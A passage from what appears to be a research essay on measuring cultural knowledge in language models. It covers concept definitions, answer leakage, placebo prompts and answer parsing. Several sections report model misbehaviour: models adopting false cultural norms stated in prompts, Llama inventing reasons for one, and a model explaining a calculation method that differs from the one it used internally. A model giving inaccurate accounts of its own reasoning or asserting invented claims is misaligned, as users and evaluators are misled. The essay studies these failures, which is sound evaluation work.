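Guessing explains little of the difference in recall between students who saw category names and those who didn't, although a student who sees "weapons" might guess "cannon" without remembering it. On one 24-word list where the gain was small, students with category names wrote down 3.1 more words on average and got 1.7 more correct. Tulving and Pearlstone estimated from word-association norms that guessing would make only about 0.16 of those 3.1 extra words correct.

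The names worked by bringing back whole categories. Once students had recalled one word from a category with several words, they recalled as many of its words without the names as with them, 2.32 on average. Similarly, if a model doesn't connect Mei's remark with *yuan*, the name may bring back everything the model has stored about the concept.

An even weaker reminder can be enough. In *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980), 27 students memorized three stories. In one, a general can't send his whole army down any one of the mined roads to a fortress, so he sends small groups down many roads at once. The students then had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumor with rays when any ray strong enough would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions.

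The experimenters told 12 of the students that one of the stories might give them a hint, but not which story. Eleven of them (92%) found the solution. Of the 15 who weren't told this, three (20%) found it, two of them only partly. The groups had recalled the story about equally well, averaging 32 and 34 of its 43 elements. In a separate experiment, 8% of students who had read no story solved the problem. The groups are small, but the difference between 92% and 20% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

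Category names and bare hints support a stronger inference than a definition does because they leave out what the person has to produce. The word "weapons" doesn't reveal that "cannon" was on the list, and the hint doesn't mention rays. Telling students that the list included "cannon" would also have improved their recall, but that improvement wouldn't have been evidence of memory. A definition of *yuan* has the same weakness because it supplies the knowledge being tested.

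The comparison with models is imperfect in one respect. The experimenters had presented the words and stories themselves, so the students had encountered even the ones they couldn't recall. When a reminder fails with a model, the model may never have learned the concept.

### Taking the definition apart

Evaluators can apply the same logic by splitting the one-sentence definition into its parts. For the *yuan* item, the conditions might be:

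| Condition | Text above the scenario |
|---|---|
| Bare hint | "A Chinese concept may help in understanding this remark." |
| Name only | "The Chinese concept of yuan may help in understanding this remark." |
| Meaning only | "Chinese has a term for the connection that brings particular people into each other's lives." |
| Name and meaning | "Yuan is a Chinese term for the connection that brings particular people into each other's lives." |
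| Own definition | The model's answer to "What does the Chinese concept of yuan mean?" |

Every version mentions China, so a difference between them can't come from naming the country. The bare hint shows how much a model gains just from looking for a Chinese concept.

Suppose adding the name *yuan* makes a model switch to option B, which says that what joined the couple has ended and neither is to blame. The word itself contains nothing about couples or blame, so the model must have already known something about the concept. This is the same reasoning as with "baklava" and Turkish first names, applied to a concept instead of a country.

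Like the country hints, the name also gives a minimum estimate of how much a model knows. If *n* is the share of stored concepts that the name activates, the earlier formula puts accuracy at *k* × *n* × *u* with the name alone and at *u* with a full explanation. Dividing the first by the second gives *k* × *n*, which can't be larger than *k*, the share of concepts stored. With invented scores, two models might compare as follows:

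| | Zero | Name only | Name and meaning | Full explanation | Minimum share stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 89% |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 50% |

SAGE's three levels don't distinguish these models, and both closely resemble GPT-4o's results in Chinese. Prompting with the name shows that Model A has stored nearly all of the concepts. The result is much less informative for Model B, because the other half of the concepts may be missing or their names may be poor reminders. For example, "yuan" in English is also the Chinese currency, an ambiguity that the Chinese character for the concept would avoid. Other names, such as "filial piety", partly explain the concept, so a gain from them could involve some teaching.

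A good score with the meaning alone is harder to interpret, because a description can also remind the model of a concept it already knows, as a crossword clue does. A more useful test is whether adding the name raises the score further. To a model that has never encountered *yuan*, the name is an arbitrary label and should add almost nothing. If accuracy rises from 0.70 with the meaning alone to 0.85 with both, the name probably helped the model recall something the definition leaves out, such as what people say about *yuan* when a couple parts. If accuracy doesn't rise, the definition may have taught the model enough, or it may have been enough to remind the model of the concept without the name.

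Invented concepts would show how much a single sentence can teach, because no model can have learned them in training and any improvement comes from the prompt. Suppose that *velok*, on an imaginary island, is the debt a person owes to anyone who has seen them weep. Ilan cries at his brother's funeral beside a neighbor he hardly knows, and the next morning he mends her fence. Asked why, a model that hasn't seen the definition might reasonably answer that he wants a distraction from his grief. The correct answer, given the definition, is that he owed her for having seen him cry.

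If GPT-4o gained 0.44 on such items too, its gain on SAGE would require no stored knowledge. If it gained only 0.15, teaching would probably not explain most of the SAGE gain. Both conclusions assume that the two sets of items are equally hard, which is difficult to arrange. The definition of *velok* nearly gives the answer, while the definition of *yuan* leaves the reader to work out how it applies to a separation. Evaluators could match the sets by giving the items and one-sentence definitions to people who know none of the concepts, then keeping items on which these people do equally well. They would also have to keep inventing new concepts, since later models may train on the published ones.

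No one appears to have run this full set of comparisons on cultural scenarios. The nearest result comes from Chomphooyod and colleagues' Southeast Asian items. Naming the topic helped much less than explaining it, but many of the items already contained the name.

### Why a correct definition is weak evidence

In the last condition in the table of prompts, the model is given only the name of the concept and writes the definition itself. If it defines *yuan* accurately and then chooses B with that definition above the scenario, it didn't need to learn anything from the evaluator's sentence. If it describes *yuan* as individual destiny, its knowledge is missing or wrong. If the definition is right but the answer is still wrong, the model probably has trouble applying the concept to the scenario.

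It would be simpler to ask only for the definition and count the concept as known if the definition is right. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, give reason to distrust this shortcut. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had defined correctly. GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, produced words that didn't rhyme when asked to follow one, and then recognized that they didn't rhyme. The average failure rates were:

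| Task | Reported failure rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying: is this example an instance of the concept? | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Generating: produce an instance that meets given constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing: change an example so that it does or doesn't qualify | 0.40 | 40% |

The first two columns of numbers differ for classifying because a model that guesses on yes-or-no questions is right half the time. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore doubled the error rate, so that 1 means no better than guessing. The doubling makes classifying look like the hardest task, although it has the fewest wrong answers. But 0.55 is still a high rate, because if a model either knows an answer or guesses, it knew the answer to only 45% of the questions.

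The researchers' explanation starts from how exams work for people. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and write haikus that are all wrong in the same way. Because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, a few well-chosen questions can rule out all of them. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of such questions a keystone. If *F* is the set of ways in which people interpret a concept and *f\** is the correct interpretation, a set of questions *S* is a keystone if:

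> for every f in F: if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*

If a model's interpretation falls outside *F*, the model can answer every question in *S* correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the façades of Potemkin villages. Requiring correct classifications as well as a correct definition improved the models' later performance only modestly.

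The study's weak point is that it gives no failure rate for people. Mancoridis and colleagues rely on examples of mistakes that they say no human who understood the concept would make. That is convincing for rhymes. But some classification questions used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioral scientists decided which posts showed a given bias. A person who can define the sunk cost fallacy might well disagree with the scientists about a particular post.

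None of the concepts is cultural in SAGE's sense, and models may be especially weak at rhyme and meter because they process pieces of text rather than sounds. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old, and no one appears to have repeated the benchmark with current ones. Explicit reasoning didn't clearly help in these tests. DeepSeek-R1 did somewhat better than DeepSeek-V3 at classifying but worse at editing, where it had a failure rate of 0.52 and DeepSeek-V3 had 0.36.

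Even so, the results weaken two possible inferences about *yuan*. A model that defines the concept correctly may be unable to use it. Such a model may also fail in the name-only condition, since that condition names the concept much as a question such as "Is this a slant rhyme?" does.

A second test suggests that these failures often don't come from a stable misconception. Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judge their own output. A model with a consistent but wrong idea of a slant rhyme should still agree with itself. GPT-4o disagreed with itself in 32% of cases, compared with 1.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini.

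*Potemkin* implies that there is nothing behind the definition. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) disputes this in a reply, arguing that a model may have several of the abilities that make up understanding without the connections between them that we expect in people. In its example, Claude could explain a sound method for a calculation, but analysis of its internal workings showed that it had used a different one. On this account, behavior alone can't show whether the relevant machinery is absent, unused, misapplied or overridden. The first three correspond to missing, unactivated and misapplied knowledge. The fourth would apply if a model correctly interpreted Mei's remark but chose option C, that she wants Javier to try again, because its training favors hopeful answers.

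### Recognizing a correct definition

An evaluator might avoid some of these problems by showing the model a definition and asking whether it is right. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, did this with 4,618 definitions from an international standard. They made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or replacing key words. They expected models to accept nearly all of the correct definitions and many of the false ones. Most models did the opposite and rejected both:

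| Model | Correct definitions accepted | False definitions accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6% | 37.0% | 37.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 5.6% | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.2% | 3.9% | 29.3 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 10.4% | 22.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 7.9% | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 16.3% | 3.8% | 12.5 |

GPT-5.2 would look like an expert if tested only on false definitions and ignorant if tested only on correct ones. The difference between a model's acceptance rates for correct and false definitions is more informative than either rate alone. By that measure, every model can distinguish the two to some extent, and Opus 4.6 does so slightly better than the others even though it accepts far more false definitions. *CultureForest*'s paired knowledge check has the same advantage.

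The models accepted few correct definitions, but they may still have known the terms. The published prompt has a slot for the definition but none for the term. If the models saw no term, they had to guess what was being defined, and many could reasonably have called the definition inadequate. Some of the "false" definitions are also only incomplete, so accepting them isn't clearly a mistake.

One of those incomplete definitions gives the most direct evidence that a definition can act as a reminder. The standard defines standby redundancy as keeping spare elements idle until a failure occurs in a primary element. After Ejaz and colleagues deleted "in a primary element", GPT-5.2 with reasoning accepted the definition and restored the missing idea in its explanation. Opus 4.6 did the same with a definition of a memory-management technique.

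Evaluators could look for this in weak injection by asking models to explain their answers. The one-sentence definition of *yuan* doesn't mention that people use it to explain why relationships end. A model that mentions this use has probably recalled it, although a careful reader could work it out from Mei's remark. A correct detail that neither the definition nor the scene suggests, such as the fuller word *yuanfen*, would be a more reliable sign of recall.

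### From the situation to the word

Asking what *yuan* means also tests only one direction, from word to meaning. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses potemkin understanding alongside the "reversal curse", in which models that learned "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A". For example, a model may name a celebrity's parent but fail to name the celebrity when given the parent. Texts that explain *yuan* usually give the word before its meaning, but a scenario item requires the model to get from a description of two people to the concept.

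Calderon and colleagues asked models about their Wikipedia facts in both directions. Models did worse when a question reversed the order in which the text had presented the two parts of a fact. But when the same questions came with four options, the models recognized the right answer equally well in both directions. The researchers conclude that the difficulty with reversed questions is mainly a failure of recall.

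This suggests another condition for testing cultural concepts. An evaluator could list *yuan*, *mianzi* (face), *guanxi* (personal connections) and *xiao* (filial piety) by their Chinese names, without the translations, and ask which one Mei's remark expresses. A model that reliably chooses *yuan* must know something about it, since the list includes neither the meanings nor the answer. Students in the tumor experiment had a similar hint when they learned that one of three stories might help.

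Calderon and colleagues count a fact as stored if the model gets it right more than half the time on at least one prompt that resembles the original text. They count it as known only if the model passes that threshold on all four questions about it, two in each direction. One successful prompt is enough to show storage because the answer isn't in the prompt, but the model can fail on a prompt even when the fact is stored.

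When allowed to reason before answering, the model recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that it had stored but didn't know by this standard. Reasoning adds no outside information, so it can't teach the model a concept the way a definition can. But it can lead to a right answer by inference or educated guessing, so Calderon and colleagues turn it off when they test for storage.

Other researchers have looked for "hidden knowledge", facts that are detectable in a model's internal states but missing from its answers. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some of it may be ordinary stored knowledge that the model can recall only in the right context. A model that doesn't recall the concept from the name "yuan" in an English prompt might recall it from the Chinese character, from *yuanfen* or from the opening words of a proverb about it. Evaluators should try several of these reminders before they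 conclude that the definition taught the model something new.

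## Does a detailed explanation give away the answer?

A detailed explanation can raise a model's score in two ways that require no understanding of the culture. One is answer leakage, where the explanation restates the correct option. The other is text compliance, where the model answers according to whatever the prompt states about a culture, even if the prompt states the opposite of the truth. Evaluators need different tests for these because leakage is a flaw in the explanation, while compliance is how the model responds to prompts.

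### How an explanation leaks

In the error case from Guo and colleagues, the text explained the concept "in this specific context", which comes close to interpreting the scenario for the model.

The strong text for *yuan* has the same fault, and not only in its last sentence:

| Words in the explanation | Effect on the options |
|---|---|
| "an unlikely but meaningful meeting" | Rules out D, a coincidence with no meaning |
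| "not the course of one person's life" | Rules out A, that each was always going to reach this point |
| "accept the separation without blaming anyone" | Rules out C, that she wants him to try again, and nearly restates B |

A model could choose B from this text without reading about the train or Mei's smile. The following version is about as long but never mentions a separation:

> Yuan is a Chinese term for the connection that brings particular people into each other's lives. The idea has Buddhist roots and treats such connections as the result of many causes that nobody fully controls. People speak of yuan between relatives, classmates or colleagues, and even between a traveler and a place. It may last a lifetime or only an afternoon. Someone with a happy marriage may credit yuan instead of personal effort, which helps avoid envy.

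Most of these details come from Liu and Huang. To reach option B, a reader now has to work out that if nobody controls the causes, neither Mei nor Javier is to blame, and that four years may be as long as their connection was going to last. The item is supposed to test this reasoning.

Even in the rewrite, only option B mentions something joining the couple, so a model could still pick it because it shares the explanation's topic. Changing the other options would help. Option C, for example, could become "What joined them is still there, and she wants him to try again."

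Removing the leak also leaves the explanation incomplete, because accepting a break-up is one of the typical uses of the word that Hsu and Hwang describe. If a model fails with the rewritten explanation, it may have been unable to apply the concept, or it may have needed the missing fact. An evaluator could instead keep the full explanation and write a scenario about a less typical use, such as a man turning down a good apartment because he feels no *yuan* with it.

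### Testing an explanation for leaks

The most direct test is to remove the scenario. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for hints that help models answer questions about images. The model that wrote the training hints had seen the correct answers, so there was a real risk that the hints would reveal them. The test removes the image and the question, then compares how well a model picks the answer from the four options with and without the hint. The researchers also read 100 hints and found none that revealed or implied the answer.

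Suppose a model answers the *yuan* question without seeing the scenario, and picks B 30% of the time from the options alone and 80% of the time after also reading the explanation. With no scenario to interpret, the explanation must be pointing to the answer. If the score from the options alone is far above the 25% expected from guessing, the options give the answer away, for instance because the wrong replies are rude.

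A cheaper check is to count the words that the added text shares with the answer. Arif and colleagues did something similar with statements of what people in a country value. For a scenario about feedback on a faulty project plan in Thailand, the value statement is that avoiding harm or offense is important, and the norm is that people avoid direct criticism. A language model wrote the value statements from the norms, so they could have been the same norms in other words. The table gives the increase, in percentage points, in answers that fit the real custom when the prompt includes the value as well as the country:

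| Model | No content words shared with the norm (2,208 scenarios) | One shared (896) | Two or more shared (391) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 11.1 | 14.0 | 21.7 |
| Gemma | 6.6 | 10.8 | 12.7 |
| Qwen | 9.4 | 14.1 | 17.1 |

Gains are larger when the explanation shares words with the answer, but most of the effect remains when it doesn't. However, checking for shared words misses paraphrases such as "nobody is at fault" and "neither is to blame", which have no content words in common.

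A language model can check an explanation for paraphrases of the answer. *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025) uses a language model to judge whether hints reveal too much. Such judgments need checking by hand. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), a language model that looked for answers in written reasoning reached an F1 of only 75 on science questions and 70 on law-school admission questions, compared with human labels.

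A better way to prevent leaks would be to have people write the explanations without seeing the options. SAGE already has suitable material, because its experts wrote a definition and usage notes for every concept. Evaluators could use the same text for all of the roughly 22 items on a concept, which would make it hard to tailor the text to any one item. Some leaks would still occur by chance, since a writer who has never seen Mei's scenario might mention break-ups.

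### Adjusting the score

Research on model explanations offers a way to allow for leaks that an evaluator can't remove. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied whether an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answer. They used a small language model as the observer and counted an explanation as leaking if the observer could predict the answer from the explanation alone. Explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time on one set of questions and 97% on another. Hase and colleagues don't consider this a defect, because a good explanation of an answer often implies the answer.

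Their score can be adapted to graded injection. Let *G₁* be the average injection gain on items where the model can choose the right option from the explanation without the scenario, and *G₀* the average gain on the other items. Then:

> adjusted gain = (G₀ + G₁) / 2

Suppose 800 of 1,000 items leak and have a gain of 0.55, while the other 200 have a gain of 0.15. The ordinary gain is then 0.47 and the adjusted gain is 0.35. For graded injection, *G₀*, the gain on the non-leaking items, is probably the most useful of these numbers, because the adjusted gain still gives half its weight to leaking items.

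Sorting the items is error-prone. With four options, a model that guesses will put about a quarter of the clean items in the leaking group. The model can also miss leaks. When Hase and colleagues did the observer's task themselves on a sample of explanations, they could predict the answer from 87 of the 214 that the small model had classed as clean. If every explanation leaks, there is no *G₀* and the score is undefined.

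Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, show what happens without any adjustment. They tested a measure called rationale quality, which *REV* (2022) describes as the gain in accuracy from adding an explanation, with no allowance for leakage. Injection gain has the same form. One of their true-or-false questions is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, and the explanation lists facts such as "People can ride horses." The researchers compared these facts with versions that state the answer:

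| Added text | Rationale quality | Leak-resistant score |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.138 | 0.115 |
| Facts and "The answer is True" | 0.406 | 0.119 |
| "The answer is True" | 0.406 | 0.038 |

The two scores use different scales, so values can be compared only within a column. The bare answer scores as high on rationale quality as the facts and the answer together, and about three times as high as the facts alone.

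To get the leak-resistant score, Jiang and colleagues train a small model to predict the answer from the explanation and find the words it relies on. They then rewrite those words to suit each possible answer and train an evaluator model to ignore the differences between the versions. This works for comparing explanations, but researchers can't retrain GPT-4o this way to measure its injection gain.

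### When the prompt states a false norm

An explanation that doesn't reveal the answer can still raise scores if the model simply follows what it is told. The best evidence comes from CultureLens, a test set of 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries. Arif and colleagues built it and ran it on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.5 27B. DeepSeek-V4-Pro generated each scenario, along with a true norm and one that contradicts it.

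There are eight conditions. The prompt contains no evidence, the country, a value, the true norm, the country with the value, the country with the true norm, all three, or the country with the false norm. In one format the model chooses between two actions, and in the other it writes its own advice. Two language models then judge whether the advice fits the documented custom, without seeing what the prompt had stated. They agreed with human raters about 86% of the time. The percentages of free answers that fit the custom were:

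| Added to the prompt | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| True norm | 76.0 | 77.4 | 82.4 |
| Country and true norm | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| Country and false norm | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

Llama and Gemma did far worse with a false norm than with no evidence. On the two-option questions, the false norm lowered accuracy to between 29% and 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the models were actively choosing the wrong action. If the test had stopped at the fourth row, all three models would have seemed to handle cultural norms very well.

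A fairer comparison uses only cases where the stated norm contradicts the answer the model would otherwise have given. When the country was given, Llama adopted such a norm 85% of the time if it was true and 74% if it was false. The rates were 85% and 77% for Gemma, and 85% and 49% for Qwen. Arif and colleagues conclude that a high score with a true norm isn't evidence that Llama or Gemma understands the culture.

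Naming the country did not help the models catch the error. Llama and Gemma gave the right advice 9 to 11 points less often when the prompt named the country than when it gave the false norm alone, and Qwen's result hardly changed. The source of the claim mattered much more. The researchers kept the wording of the false norm and changed how the prompt introduced it:

| Presentation of the false norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
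|---|---|---|---|
| "According to a guide to local customs" | 6.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| No source | 18.0 | 15.2 | 48.0 |
| "Someone told me this" | 30.5 | 45.0 | 86.0 |
| User adds "I am not sure this is right" | 43.2 | 59.5 | 91.0 |

Qwen's advantage disappears when the norm comes from a guide. This matters for strong injection because a detailed explanation of a concept usually reads like a guide entry.

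When Qwen followed a false norm, it may sometimes have treated the norm as a condition the user had set rather than accepting it as true. In 12 of 15 sampled answers that followed a false norm, Qwen attributed it to the prompt, and in five it also mentioned the real custom before deferring. Llama more often presented the false norm as fact and sometimes invented reasons for it. For example, it said that men in Spain avoid shaking hands with the left hand because people consider that hand unclean.

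### What happens inside the models

Arif and colleagues also looked for the point at which a false norm takes over. A mechanism called attention lets each position in the text draw on earlier positions. The researchers left the false norm in the prompt but stopped the model from attending to it while it wrote the answer. On 400 scenarios, the share of answers that fitted the real custom changed as follows:

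| | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| False norm in the prompt | 18.0% | 14.2% |
| Same prompt, access to the norm blocked | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| No norm in the prompt | 58.8% | 68.0% |

Blocking an equally long piece of the scenario instead had little effect, so the recovery didn't come from merely disrupting the model.

The researchers then separated out the scenarios that a model had answered correctly when given only the country. On these, blocking the false norm raised the share of right answers from 25.5% to 88.9% in Llama and from 17.6% to 85.7% in Gemma. On the other scenarios, the share with blocking reached only 13.9% in Llama and 25.8% in Gemma. So in most of the first group, the model could produce the right answer but gave the wrong one because of the added sentence.

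A prompt doesn't change the weights, so a false sentence can't delete what a model has stored, and a model that can't read the sentence should answer much as if it weren't there. That makes this result less informative than where the effect occurs. Blocking the norm in four of Llama's 32 layers produced 73% of the full effect, and blocking it in six of Gemma's 48 produced 86%. Blocking it in the same number of later layers had almost no effect.

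Qwen's design doesn't allow this kind of blocking in most layers, so the researchers instead overwrote the internal numbers at the norm's position with an average taken from the scenario text. They repeated this at different layers in all three models. Overwriting has little effect once a model has passed the norm's content on to other positions. The effect faded at nearly the same layers for true and false norms, which suggests that the models take in both the same way. In Qwen, early overwriting raised the share of right answers from 47.0% to 76.5% on 200 scenarios.

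Past the middle layers, the models' internal states differ depending on whether a norm is true of the country. In Llama and Gemma, however, this difference barely predicted which false norms the model would reject, with a score of 0.575, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Qwen the score was 0.731.

### Training models to resist

If compliance is a habit, training should be able to change it. Arif and colleagues trained one version of each model on good answers to prompts that gave only the country. They trained another on a mixture that also included values, true norms, and false norms that the answer corrects. For Llama, the percentages of free answers that fitted the custom were:

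| Version of Llama | Country | Country and true norm | Country and false norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.6 | 93.3 | 17.3 |
| Trained on country prompts | 70.4 | 99.6 | 5.7 |
| Trained with false norms as well | 70.1 | 86.9 | 85.4 |

Gemma and Qwen changed in the same way, reaching 87.6% and 92.4% with false norms after the second kind of training. The models also improved on eight countries that the training left out, so they had learned a way of handling claims, not just facts about particular places.

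Training the models to reject false norms lowered their scores with true norms by 5 to 7 points. It also made them less likely to respect unusual requests from people in a scenario, such as a host who wants a guest to keep their shoes on. The original Llama followed such requests 74.9% of the time, and the retrained version 25.6%. Adding examples of these requests to the training raised that rate to 100%, but Llama then rejected fewer false norms when the prompt named no country (66.6%, down from 80.4%).

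These results suggest a problem with strong injection, which supplies only true text. Under this test, the version of Llama that accepts nearly every norm would rank first, at 99.6%, and the version that is much better at telling true norms from false ones would rank last.

### What compliance means for a strong-injection score

The CultureLens models could often answer correctly on their own but followed the text instead. A high strong-injection score therefore reflects a mix of understanding and compliance with the text, and the score alone doesn't show how much is due to each.

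A model that follows the explanation and turns a stated norm into suitable advice has still applied the concept correctly. With an invented concept such as *velok*, following the text is the only sensible thing to do, and NORMAD's explicit-rule condition instructs models to judge by the given rule. The *u* in the earlier formula can therefore still describe how well a model uses what the prompt supplies, but a high *u* can't show that the model knew the concept beforehand or would notice if the explanation were wrong.

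The finding also may not extend to other models or prompts. The three models are open and moderate in size, all the prompts are in English, and Arif and colleagues note that larger or proprietary models may follow false norms less often. A one-sentence norm is closer to an instruction than a paragraph about *yuan* is, so models may follow it more readily.

Evaluators could test this directly with false explanations of concepts. For *yuan*, the last sentence of the strong text might become: "When a couple parts, saying that their yuan has run out is a way of asking for another chance." A model that defines *yuan* correctly on its own but switches from B to C after reading this is following the text against its own knowledge. If it stays with B, it is probably relying on more than the explanation. The test is uninformative for a model that has never encountered the word, since it has no knowledge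 that conflicts with the false explanation.

### Strong injection as an upper bound

Guo and colleagues have a reasonable defense against some of this criticism, because they present strong injection as an approximate upper bound. Leakage and compliance mostly raise the score, so they don't invalidate it as an upper limit on what the model could do with ordinary help.

The defense is convincing for low scores but weak for high ones. LLaMA3-8B reached only 0.35 in Chinese with the detailed explanation, and if the explanation also leaked the answer, that result is even worse. But adding "The answer is B" to the prompt would also give an upper bound, close to 100% for any model that follows instructions, even though that sentence contains no information about *yuan*.

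Nor can an upper bound show that models possess the relevant knowledge. That takes a lower bound, such as the name-only score.

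## What must be controlled before a gain can be interpreted

An injection gain is only as reliable as the zero-injection score it starts from, and in SAGE some of those scores are lower than guessing would produce. Guo and colleagues' items are 62.5% multiple choice, 20.3% true/false and 17.2% short answer. They don't say how many options the multiple-choice questions have. With four options, and no credit for guesses on short answers, a model that guesses throughout should score about:

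> 0.625 × 0.25 + 0.203 × 0.5 + 0.172 × 0 ≈ 0.26

LLaMA2.5-7B scored 0.04 in Chinese and 0.03 in Spanish. More options per question wouldn't explain scores this low, because guessing at random on the true/false questions alone would earn 0.10. The number of cultural categories doesn't affect the chance of guessing an answer, yet Guo and colleagues call LLaMA's scores "near-random" and describe GPT-4o's 0.41 as only marginally above chance in their "9-dimensional framework".

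A model can score below chance by systematically choosing wrong answers. The traps that Guo and colleagues wrote into their wrong options could cause this on multiple-choice questions, but the model would also have to get most of the true/false questions wrong. It seems more likely that many of its answers didn't count.

### Answers that do not count

The SAGE prompts ask for an answer in a fixed form, such as "Correct Answer: True". Guo and colleagues score non-responses as wrong because they regard them as failures of capability. If the matching is strict, a small model that writes a sensible paragraph without the required phrase may get no credit.

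The reported score is *v* × *A*, where *v* is the share of answers that the scoring procedure can read and *A* is the accuracy of those answers. A model that guessed on every question would score 0.04 if about 15% of its answers were readable.

If unreadable answers count as wrong, a model's score can rise simply because more of its answers are readable. Suppose 80% of a model's readable answers are right at every injection level, but the share that is readable rises from 50% with no injection to 95% with strong injection. Its score rises from 0.40 to 0.76, although it understands the scenarios no better than before. An increase in readable answers could also help explain why later teams got scores near 90 on SAGE without mentioning any added background.

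Adding cultural context can affect whether a model answers. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3.5 refused a question about homosexuality under all ten prompt wordings that asked it to answer as a person from Libya. Context can also reduce refusals, since GPT-4o refused many of Veselovsky and colleagues' questions when the prompt stated no country.

Some researchers analyze only the outputs they can parse, as in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), a study of cultural values. This removes formatting errors from the score, but it also raises the score of a model that declines difficult questions. If the model declines different questions at each level, the levels are no longer compared on the same items.

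In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) gave unreadable answers a default label to keep every text in the comparison. Only 25 answers were unreadable, so this choice hardly affected their results. In 14 of them, GPT-4o rated a Polish text in Polish instead of English. A test in Chinese and Spanish could easily have the same problem.

A better approach is to count non-responses separately, as *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) does in a simulated housing survey. Evaluators can then report the share of readable answers at each level, the overall score, and the accuracy on items with a readable answer at every level. If the gain disappears on those items, it came from formatting or refusals.

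Using another language model to extract answers adds errors. Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*, used GPT-3.5 to find the final choice in longer responses. They checked 50 of these extractions by hand and found that three didn't match. With a sample that small, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 16%.

### Why a placebo is needed

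Adding a relevant fact to a prompt may change a model's answers because of the fact itself or simply because the prompt contains more text. Mukherjee and colleagues compare cultural prompting to a drug trial without a control group. If patients improve, the drug may have worked, or any pill might have had the same effect.

To separate these effects, the researchers gave four models cultural cues, such as a country or a favorite food, and placebo cues, such as a house number or a favorite programming language. They used 50 questions from each of four tests. Two concerned culture, and the others covered school and college science and everyday ethics. Only GPT-4 behaved roughly as it should, changing its answers less on the science questions and in response to placebo cues. The answers of Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-3.5 varied about as much with the placebo cues as with the cultural ones.

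On the science test, cultural cues changed up to 15 of Llama's 50 answers. Mentioning India changed 7 and mentioning biryani changed 14. In one ethics question, a person picks a neighbor's prized roses. When the prompt described someone learning the programming language Groovy, Llama called picking the roses acceptable because the sentence was grammatical. It called the same act unacceptable when the language was Java.

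These results measure how much answers vary, not how often they are right. Random changes in both directions can leave accuracy unchanged, so the results don't imply that a placebo would have raised GPT-4o's SAGE score by 0.44. The models are also old, but Schäfer and colleagues tested the same idea on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by having them rate how polite or offensive texts were. Placebo details such as a zodiac sign changed the ratings substantially, sometimes by more than demographic details did, but in no consistent direction.

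Schäfer and colleagues ran each experiment only once and used the models' default settings, which normally allow some randomness. Some of the changes may therefore have occurred even if the prompt had stayed the same. Evaluators should repeat the zero-injection test to see how many answers change without any injection.

A placebo can change the interpretation of a result. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), models did worse on problems when they first read a set of proposed solutions than when they solved the problems from scratch. Placebo text, consisting of solutions to unrelated problems, lowered accuracy by 16.4 percentage points. Replacing it with relevant solutions raised accuracy by 4.5 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Most of the loss occurred even with irrelevant text, but without the placebo it would have seemed that bad solutions had misled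 the models.

However, the placebo wasn't entirely inert. Of the 192 wrong answers that models gave after reading it, 104 matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems. The placebo in a cultural test therefore shouldn't contain anything that resembles one of the options.

For the *yuan* item, the sentence above the scenario might be:

> Jieqi is a Chinese term for the 24 periods that divide the traditional solar year.

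This has the same form as the definition of *yuan*, mentions China and introduces a Chinese word, but is no help with Mei's remark. The strong version would be a paragraph about the calendar as long as the explanation of *yuan*. The injection gain then splits into two parts:

> strong − zero = (placebo − zero) + (strong − placebo)

If GPT-4o scored 0.41 with no background, 0.80 with the placebo and 0.91 with the explanation, only 0.11 of its 0.50 gain would depend on what the explanation contained. The other 0.39 might come from better formatting or from a cue to think about Chinese culture. The share of readable answers would help distinguish the two.

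### Length, wording and position

Lengthening a prompt can change a model's accuracy even when the added text is irrelevant. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) placed thousands of extra tokens between the information in a problem and the question about it. Accuracy usually fell, even when the extra tokens were blank spaces. But Gemini's score on a set of math problems rose from 83.2% to 90.9% with 7,500 blank tokens, so added text can also produce a gain when it contains no information.

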